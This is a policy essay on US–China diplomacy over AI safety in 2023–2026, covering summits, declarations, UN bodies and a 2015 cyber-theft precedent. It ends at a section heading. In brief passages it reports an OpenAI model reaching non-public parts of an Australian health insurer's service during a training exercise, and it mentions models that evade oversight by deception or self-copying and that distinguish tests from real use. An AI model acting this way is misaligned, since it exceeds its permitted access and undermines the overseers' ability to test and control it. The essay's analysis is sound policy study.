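Before Trump's visit to Beijing, Chinese experts were asking for the talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to Concordia. Just before the visit, the *People's Daily* described AI safety as a shared challenge for China and the United States. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argued that only these two countries had the resources to bring the rest of the world to an effective agreement. It cited Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments that spring, as an example of how quickly the risks were growing.

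After Trump's visit from 13 to 15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments. It did not say what the dialogue would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called future talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

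Despite Bessent's enthusiasm, AI seems to have been a minor subject at the summit. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Trump's remarks on the flight home suggested little discussion of AI beyond shared safety standards. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said nobody had discussed chip export controls. A week after the visit, the United States had not issued a statement to match China's announcement of a dialogue.

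This fits a wider difference in how the governments presented the summit. Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that "Washington came away advertising deals," while Beijing "came away advertising a doctrine" of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". China has repeated that phrase in later accounts of meetings with Trump, and now includes AI among the subjects under it.

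Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In July, former American officials were still arguing that the talks would be worth holding. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports their view that Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses. If they are right, a dialogue could be useful even without an agreement, though each side would have reason to limit what the other learned.

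### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks finally began in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Bessent and Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic discussions in some detail and AI in one sentence. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the AI talks the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

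Putting AI into the trade talks has the advantage that the officials already knew each other, since this was the eighth round, and both governments wanted the talks to continue. But a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt discussions about AI safety. Combining the two subjects also makes it harder to keep export controls out of the conversation, as McGuire wants to do. The Geneva meeting had shown how easily export controls could dominate, even when the meeting was only about AI.

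Bessent pressed for an incident channel over the weekend. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump seemed to rule out anything more ambitious. He had begun calling AI "super intelligence", and wrote that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi didn't quite agree, saying that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control" (quoted in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

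Late on the night of 25 September, after the summit, the White House released a fact sheet announcing that the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and had agreed on a channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two results and said the next round of the dialogue would follow in November. Earlier that day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement.

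The main disagreement was over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence. In November, Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the next summit used the Chinese for "super intelligence" only when summarising Trump's remarks, and kept the ordinary term for Xi's. This is a small matter, but it shows that one government's announcement that "both leaders agreed" can mean less than it appears to.

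ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement as one page long and "light on details". It says the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises between them and communicating during them. The memorandum could also help with Xiao Qian's worry that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack.

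Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact looked like an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents. If so, it would require officials to meet even when no summit is near. So far, the AI talks have followed the presidents' calendar. The New York session took place four days before Xi arrived at the White House, and the two governments scheduled the next one for the month of the Shenzhen summit.

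### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, before he left for China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. The speech was reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted each side to have a direct way to alert the other to serious incidents. China's public summary did not list pre-release testing or human command as subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

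An exchange of testing methods would be the most useful of these for AI safety, because it could change how models are tested before anyone uses them. It would also go much further than the Geneva talks, where by McGuire's account the Americans did most of the talking about risk. But Bessent was describing his hopes for a meeting, and he didn't suggest that China had agreed to test anything.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies could rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi met three days later, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, farm purchases, Taiwan and Iran, so the presidents can't have spent long on AI.

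Three accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI then appeared. Trump told NBC that they both wanted at least some minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI alone.

The Chinese account did not mention guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". It also says the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

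The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he changed the wording again, saying that nobody should launch a major military operation without involving a human.

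If the agreement required a person to be involved in every military decision that uses AI, drones could not choose their own targets. If it required this only for launching a major operation, a general could approve an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose targets. "Involved" is weaker than the 2024 wording, under which a human would make the decision. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

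The evidence that China agreed to Bessent's broadest version is thin, because it comes from one American official speaking on television. Xi's words about human control are consistent with what Bessent said, but also with a much weaker commitment. They don't show that the Shenzhen meeting changed China's position, because Xi had used nearly the same words in September and Chinese officials had been using similar ones since 2021. If China did agree to the broadest version, McGuire was wrong to think that the two governments would accept such a limit only on nuclear weapons.

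### Comparing the two sides' accounts

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account | How the two sides would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on "AI protocols", to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A "constructive exchange" and a dialogue between governments | Neither side said |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents | A further round in November; no published procedure for the channel |
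| Shenzhen, November | Minimum guardrails (Trump); human involvement in military decisions (Bessent) | Coordination against safety risks; AI under human control | Neither side said |

The American and Chinese accounts from September match closely enough to suggest that officials had negotiated the wording. In May, by contrast, each side described the talks in terms of its own concerns, and in November only the American account included the most specific commitment. The September results therefore deserve the most confidence, although they are also the least demanding.

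### Has the channel opened?

EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, had already questioned in September which incidents would count. Bessent's phrase, a "serious incident", doesn't make that clear.

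In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If a model did the same thing to a Chinese government system, US officials might regard it as a laboratory accident too minor to report, and Chinese officials who discovered it themselves might take it for espionage. An early call to Chinese officials could prevent that mistake, but only if someone at the laboratory told the US government in time and an official then decided the incident was serious enough to pass on.

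The person who received the call would also have to believe it. After the May summit, reporters asked Trump whether he had raised Chinese hacking with Xi. Trump said he had, that Xi had brought up American attacks on China in response, and that "what they do, we do too." When each government admits or assumes that the other is breaking into its networks, officials are bound to be somewhat suspicious of a message blaming an intrusion on a runaway AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That seems sensible, because officials could then learn how far to trust the channel before they needed it.

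The November round of the dialogue may not have taken place either. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for the round. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the dialogue should discuss next. A caption in the article still described the round as planned for that month. By early December there was no public report that it had taken place. Officials may have talked about AI in Shenzhen and counted that as the next exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would "advance" the dialogue. But Xinhua's accounts of the summit don't mention a separate session on AI. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

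### Why there are no rules

McGuire expects China to resist any agreement that would slow its AI industry. The American government has also been open about its reluctance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected "a globalist scheme of control", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. In September, Trump avoided new guardrails, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he again said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

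Washington has not asked Beijing to accept a rule on how companies develop or release their models, and it would probably refuse one if Beijing proposed it. The lack of rules therefore doesn't show that engagement with China has been tried and failed. Trump and Xi may disagree less than their language suggests. Xi talks about human control and Trump about freedom to innovate, but neither has proposed a limit that would require his country's companies to delay a model.

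Abiri argues in Caixin that the talks should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would move the talks from statements towards rules. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could be a start, since governments can't agree on which tests to require until they know how each other's tests work. But exchanging methods would still leave companies free to ignore the test results.

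### Surveillance, censorship and human rights

In Geneva in 2024, American officials raised surveillance and human rights with the Chinese delegation, according to Geopolitechs. Neither government has mentioned either subject in its public statements about their AI talks in 2026. The White House and Xinhua both describe the dialogue as covering "risks and benefits", which could include surveillance. Bessent's list in November covered testing, human command and incident alerts. The Chinese report of the Shenzhen summit mentions trade, drugs, the return of illegal immigrants, online fraud, AI and Taiwan, but not human rights. There is no sign that the Trump administration has made rights part of the AI talks, though public summaries leave things out and an American official may have raised a case in private.

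CSIS also says that the presidents don't appear to have raised surveillance and privacy in any substantive way in May. It was referring to Chinese technology that collects data on Americans, rather than to repression in China. Its main example was cars that record their drivers' movements and send the data to the manufacturer. Even a thorough discussion of this at the summit might have done nothing for people under surveillance in Xinjiang.

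Nothing the two governments have agreed on AI would help that person. A policing system in which an officer approves every arrest is under human control, and it isn't a military operation, an accident or a tool used by terrorists. American officials could argue that leaving rights off the agenda gives Beijing fewer reasons to walk away. That may be true, but events in 2024 don't support it very well. American officials raised human rights in Geneva, and six months later Xi still agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons.

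## What have summits, scientific reports and UN bodies that include China produced?

In November 2023, China and the United States signed a common text on AI risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. Chinese and American officials did not hold their first meeting on the subject until six months later, in Geneva. Rivals often find it easier to agree at a large meeting, because neither seems to be making a concession to the other, but the resulting texts tend to require very little of the countries that sign them.

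### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, faced opposition in his own party when he invited China to the summit at Bletchley Park. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wanted him to cancel the invitation, according to Forrest and Devlin (2023) in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*. She argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control" and that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed there. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought engaging with China "only makes us look weak". But Bob Seely, an MP who had pressed for a tougher policy on Beijing, called the invitation "broadly good news". Although he saw a risk that China would learn what everyone else was planning and then go its own way, he didn't want to exclude it before talks had started.

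Sunak invited Chinese officials only to the first day and kept the second for companies, experts and like-minded governments. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he announced that those governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. So China signed the summit's statement of concern but had no part in its most practical agreement. Sunak said that events had proved wrong both the people who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never sign. China's signature showed that a common text was possible, but it didn't resolve Truss's doubt about what China would do afterwards.

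*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which could differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That wording let each government count its existing rules as meeting the commitment. The declaration also welcomed efforts to "protect human rights and fundamental freedoms". China accepted this phrase, but there is no sign that it made anyone in China freer.

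Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, judged a year later that inviting China had been difficult but correct. He noted in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) that Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised the summit and that concern about catastrophic risk had since grown in China. Singer convenes unofficial US–China dialogues on AI, so he has some stake in engagement, and the timing doesn't show that the summit caused the growing concern. The history of CnAISDA is better evidence of the summit's influence. The invitation to Bletchley gave more standing to the scientists who later founded CnAISDA, which is probably the summit's clearest effect inside China.

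### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments issued three texts at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The United States signed all of them and China signed none. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. Ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration and an annex on scientific cooperation. In the declaration, they promised to "protect and promote democratic values", which China was very unlikely to endorse.

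Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the ministerial statement, which does not contain that phrase. China took part in the summit talks but did not sign the statement, The Independent reported. Of the summit texts, the statement was the most specific about severe risks. It describes models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies on thresholds for such risks before the next summit. They also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models developed in their own countries. The Chinese government may have disliked outside evaluation, although the text was voluntary.

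Four months after the Seoul summit, China's standards committee TC260 published its first AI safety framework, which listed many of the same dangers as the statement China had not signed there. The lack of a signature is therefore weak evidence that a government doesn't share a statement's concerns.

China signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States did not. The statement called for AI to be safe and trustworthy, among other things, but did not set the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. Vice President JD Vance warned of "excessive regulation", according to DW (2025). Britain, which had started the summits, also refused to sign. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* quotes a British spokesperson's complaint that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance".

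China, the United States, Britain and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. The version published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries as endorsers. The declaration refers to "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" but never uses the word "safety". It doesn't mention human rights, though it twice mentions respect for national sovereignty or national laws. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

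| Text | China | United States | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Warns of misuse and loss of control |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Supports joint work on safety science |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Describes dangerous abilities and plans thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Calls for safe AI but sets no thresholds |
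| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Names none |

The summits gained signatories as their texts lost content. The hosts' interests and the change of government in Washington help explain why. France used its summit to attract AI investment, and India wanted to spread access to AI. China's presence doesn't explain the change, because China was also at Bletchley, where the text was much clearer about danger. China did not sign the Seoul text that came closest to a working plan, and the countries that did sign it let the plan for thresholds lapse.

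### The International AI Safety Report

The week before the summit, Sunak proposed an international panel to review the science of AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. Every country at Bletchley agreed to nominate experts, and Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead the work, which produced the International AI Safety Report.

Chinese experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in several roles. China nominated a member of the advisory panel, which gave technical feedback on drafts. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The United States is not listed as having nominated a panel member, although many Americans wrote or reviewed parts of the text. The 18 industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but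 no Chinese companies, even though Chinese companies would also have to act on the evidence.

The report makes no policy recommendations, and its writers, not governments, decide the final text. A government can therefore nominate an expert without accepting the conclusions, but it cannot weaken a finding it dislikes, as diplomats can when they negotiate a declaration.

A document like this can still be useful without legal force. It gives officials who distrust each other a description of the risks that neither side wrote. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar, has proposed organising the US–China dialogue around the report's three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. She would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, where she sees the best chance of early cooperation. The report also gives testers practical warnings, for example that models increasingly distinguish tests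 from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. TC260 described the same problem in its framework seven months later, though the committee could have learned of it from many other publications.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore brought researchers together in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on which safety problems most need work. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the latest Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions. The contributors include staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group and the testing body CAICT, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. The Singapore meetings therefore involved Chinese companies in a way the International AI Safety Report did not, but no contributors are listed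 from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

The recommendations are much more specific than any summit declaration. For open-weight models, which are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones by the consensus's estimate, they include:

- retraining a model for harmful purposes before release, to see how dangerous it could become in someone else's hands;
- filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because this is currently the hardest safeguard for a user to remove;
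- developing ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and checking that nobody can easily teach it again;
- preparing society for misuse, since developers can't rely on prevention once the weights are public.

The test for malicious retraining would help fill the gap that the companies' Seoul commitments left on open weights. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent no more access than it needs, keeping records of what it does and making sure people can interrupt it.

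The consensus describes itself as "not a policy document", and nobody checks whether contributors' employers follow it. It acknowledges that better research isn't enough. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

It is difficult to show that the consensus has changed any company's behaviour. In October 2026 Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its next open-weight model, which is close to what the document had recommended three months earlier. But Moonshot did not contribute to the document and had other reasons to act, described earlier. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its own tests in February 2026, before the second Singapore meeting, so the new edition can't have been the cause, though an earlier meeting may have helped. There is good reason to expect some influence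 in future, because staff from CAICT, which tests Chinese models, discuss these methods in Singapore.

### At the General Assembly

The United States and China also supported each other's resolutions at the United Nations in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted by consensus an American-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese-led text on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States supported. The titles reflect what each government most wanted to discuss, and neither had to give up much to endorse the other's resolution.

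Neither resolution is binding. The American one, which China co-sponsored, called on states to stop using AI systems that can't comply with international human rights law. If China had acted on that, it would have had to reconsider the police platform behind mass detention in Xinjiang. Co-sponsoring a consensus text is therefore weak evidence of how a state behaves.

The General Assembly has since created two permanent bodies, one of which is a scientific panel of 40 experts that assesses AI's effects and risks. Singer traces the idea for the panel to the report Britain launched at Bletchley, which suggests the summit influenced UN institutions even though its declaration required nothing. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel when the Assembly approved it in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*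 (2026).

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy and can make recommendations but cannot regulate. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, by Yao Xu of Fudan University (2026), reports that the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and considered the panel's preliminary findings.

These bodies include far more countries than the early summits did. They could eventually help a government with few AI experts write sensible rules, but there is no evidence yet that they have led China, or any other country with leading AI companies, to change how it tests or restricts models. American opposition also limits what they can achieve, since most of the developers whose models the panel would want to understand are in the United States.

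### Military AI

China has endorsed only the first of three texts from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, records who endorsed each text. China and the United States both supported the call to action at The Hague in 2023. Of the two, only the United States supported the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, and neither supported the text agreed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

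Many other governments at the Spanish summit also did not endorse its text. About 40 of the 85 states that attended endorsed it at first, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that uncertainty over relations between the United States and Europe made some countries reluctant to sign.

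Opposition to human control of nuclear weapons probably doesn't explain why China refused to endorse the blueprint in Seoul. The blueprint, as quoted by Fortune (2024), called it essential to "maintain human control and involvement" over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi accepted a similar principle in a statement with Biden from their bilateral meeting. China may have objected to the blueprint's coverage of many other military uses of AI. Beijing may also have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington, as an equal, instead of joining a text that American allies had drafted.

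In December 2025, UN member states voted on a resolution that demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The resolution goes further than the statement by Xi and Biden, which covers only the decision to use a weapon. It would also apply, for example, to software that warns of an attack. According to RSIS (2026), 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear power voted in favour. The United Nations record lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

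No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, but China abstained rather than oppose the 118 countries that did. Its diplomats may have wanted to avoid other states' disapproval, as in the arms control talks of the 1990s. Abstaining let them do that without restricting China's forces.

The United States was more openly hostile and also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation warning against "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The broader resolution still led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under the UN. No country is known to have changed a weapon, or how it uses one, because of any of these texts.

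### Does taking part let Beijing write the norms?

Some critics of engagement worry more that China will write international norms than that it will ignore them. If Chinese officials and companies help define "safe AI", the definition could come to include surveillance and censorship.

The World Internet Conference, which China launched in 2014, offers some support for this concern. In November 2025 its AI programme published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a global system centred on the United Nations. Yi Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Most of the contributors were Chinese, including people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and the online arms of the *People's Daily* and the state broadcaster. Academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia also contributed.

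Much of the framework would be uncontroversial anywhere. It credits the American government's guide to managing AI risks and discusses accidents, deepfakes and cyberattacks. But it also presents China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which require chatbots to reflect "socialist core values", as a way to reduce such risks. A foreign official who used them as a model for controlling deepfakes might copy the political controls too. Like Beijing, Zeng and colleagues also describe some countries' export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" that leaves less room for cooperation.

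By contrast, the ten principles for agents in the Singapore Consensus contain nothing like the party's content rules, although Chinese experts helped lead that project too. This suggests that who hosts the work and writes the first draft matters a great deal. Foreigners who join a Chinese-led project may lend their names to political positions they have little power to remove. When Chinese scientists join a project with broader leadership, the shared text tends to stay with technical matters. It may still leave out surveillance, an omission that helps Beijing less obviously.

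Technical standards could have a more direct effect, because they influence what governments buy. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. ITU standards are voluntary, but governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy. A standard based on the design of Chinese cameras would help Chinese companies sell more of them, and could make facial recognition in public places seem routine.

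This is a real danger, but it is better to attend ITU meetings and object than to stay away. China belongs to the ITU whether or not foreign companies and governments send engineers, and if they don't, Chinese proposals will face less opposition. Companies and governments would also have to pay for people to attend.

### WAICO and the countries left out

China has also created its own organisation, WAICO. According to Xiao, some American policymakers see it as a reply to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Yao Xu describes WAICO as a cooperation platform for the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Asia Times (2026) reported that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at the World AI Conference in July 2026.

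WAICO is too new to judge, but it could influence norms even without the power to make rules. Governments that want affordable AI may take Chinese models, training and testing tools together. Yao Xu gives the example of Malaysia, where a company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips with DeepSeek's models, and a national platform has adapted models from Z.ai. Adapting an open model gives Malaysia more independence than renting a closed one. But if its engineers don't check for the political omissions that Chinese developers trained into these models, Malaysian users will get those omissions too.

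China begins its defence of its role by complaining, fairly, that many developing countries have been left out of AI governance. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Only ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, and none of the ten was poor. Yao Xu argues that developing countries could spend a long time supplying data, buying products and following other people's rules. The Fudan team wants richer countries to help them build their own computing power, local-language models and safety tests. In October 2026 China proposed its "Xiong'an Vision", which combines UN-centred rules with more open-source cooperation for developing countries.

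Poorer countries have good reason to want these things, and the Western-led groups have offered them less than they need. But a UN-centred system would give votes to governments rather than their citizens, and autocracies would have considerable influence over rules on surveillance. Developing countries also don't always vote together. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so well under half of the UN's members supported it. The United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

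Russia had proposed that draft. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, but not China, as co-sponsors. The draft requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, in almost the same words as the American resolution of 2024.

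## Would China keep an AI safety agreement?

China and the United States have so far made few commitments on AI that either could catch the other breaking. We therefore have to judge whether China would keep a stricter agreement from its record on promises in other fields. That record suggests that China keeps a promise as long as it suits the leadership or breaking it would have serious consequences, and that it readily suspends cooperation when relations worsen.

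### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The closest precedent is China's promise about hacking. In the early 2010s, hackers in China, some of them soldiers, were stealing trade secrets from American companies. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing from companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions for cyber theft, and that summer the press reported that he was preparing to impose them. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing then sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the party's most senior officials, to negotiate, because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington.

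Obama and Xi announced an agreement on 25 September 2015. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. The two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Senior officials would review the answers twice a year, and a hotline would deal with disputes over them. The agreement included no inspections or penalties, but the threat of sanctions remained. In the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said the United States would keep using every tool it had to protect its companies.

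The agreement's wording gave China ways to deny a breach. "Knowingly" allowed Beijing to disown hackers it had not ordered to act. The reference to intent let China describe a theft from a defence contractor, or from a maker of technology with both civilian and military uses, as ordinary spying for national security. To prove a breach, the United States had to show what the hackers took, what the Chinese government knew and why it acted.

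### What FireEye measured

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American cybersecurity company FireEye, tested whether the pledge had worked. FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or supporting the Chinese state. It found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations and the rest in 25 other countries.

It then charted how many were active each month. Accounts of the chart agree that the number fell steeply but differ on when it peaked. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) puts the peak at just over 70 in September 2013, while FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016.

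Most of the fall came before the pledge. The count began to fall in mid-2014 and was just over 30 by early 2015, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*. MIT Technology Review reported that it was down to 10 at the start of September, weeks before Obama and Xi met. But FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and suspected officials had arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

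FireEye could see only part of the hacking, mostly on its customers' networks, and may have missed some intruders even there. But it had a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat. When the company announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, executives blamed the fall in Chinese activity. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also reported fewer attacks. Detectable hacking therefore probably did fall.

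### Why the hacking fell

Some analysts attribute China's compliance to Xi's domestic reforms. He was bringing the scattered hacking units of China's army, the PLA, under central control and stopping officers from making money on the side. According to the 2014 indictment, a state-owned company had hired one army unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was honouring the agreement because "they're trying to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption".

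Others think the hackers became harder to catch or changed targets. The Benton Institute's *Following US indictments, Chinese military scaled back hacks on American industry* relays reports from late 2015 that China's civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, was still stealing commercial secrets while the army cut back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites the security company Kaspersky's finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

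American officials credited their own pressure. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had been sceptical of the deal, combined this explanation with the domestic one in *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016). He suggested that Xi learned from American exposure of the hackers what his own units were doing, which helped him to control them. Goldsmith called this more cooperation than coercion.

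Goldsmith's account fits the timing well, because the hacking began to fall soon after the indictments and during Xi's reforms. Fear of sanctions could have had the same effect, but Obama did not authorise them until the hacking had been falling for months. There is little sign that anyone persuaded Chinese officials that commercial theft was wrong, though they also accepted the norm against it in writing in a similar deal with Britain a month later and in a statement by the G20 group of large economies that November.

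If Goldsmith is right, foreign tests of AI models could help in the same way. A published test could show Chinese leaders that a company's model is more dangerous than the company told them, which would give them their own reason to intervene.

### The relapse

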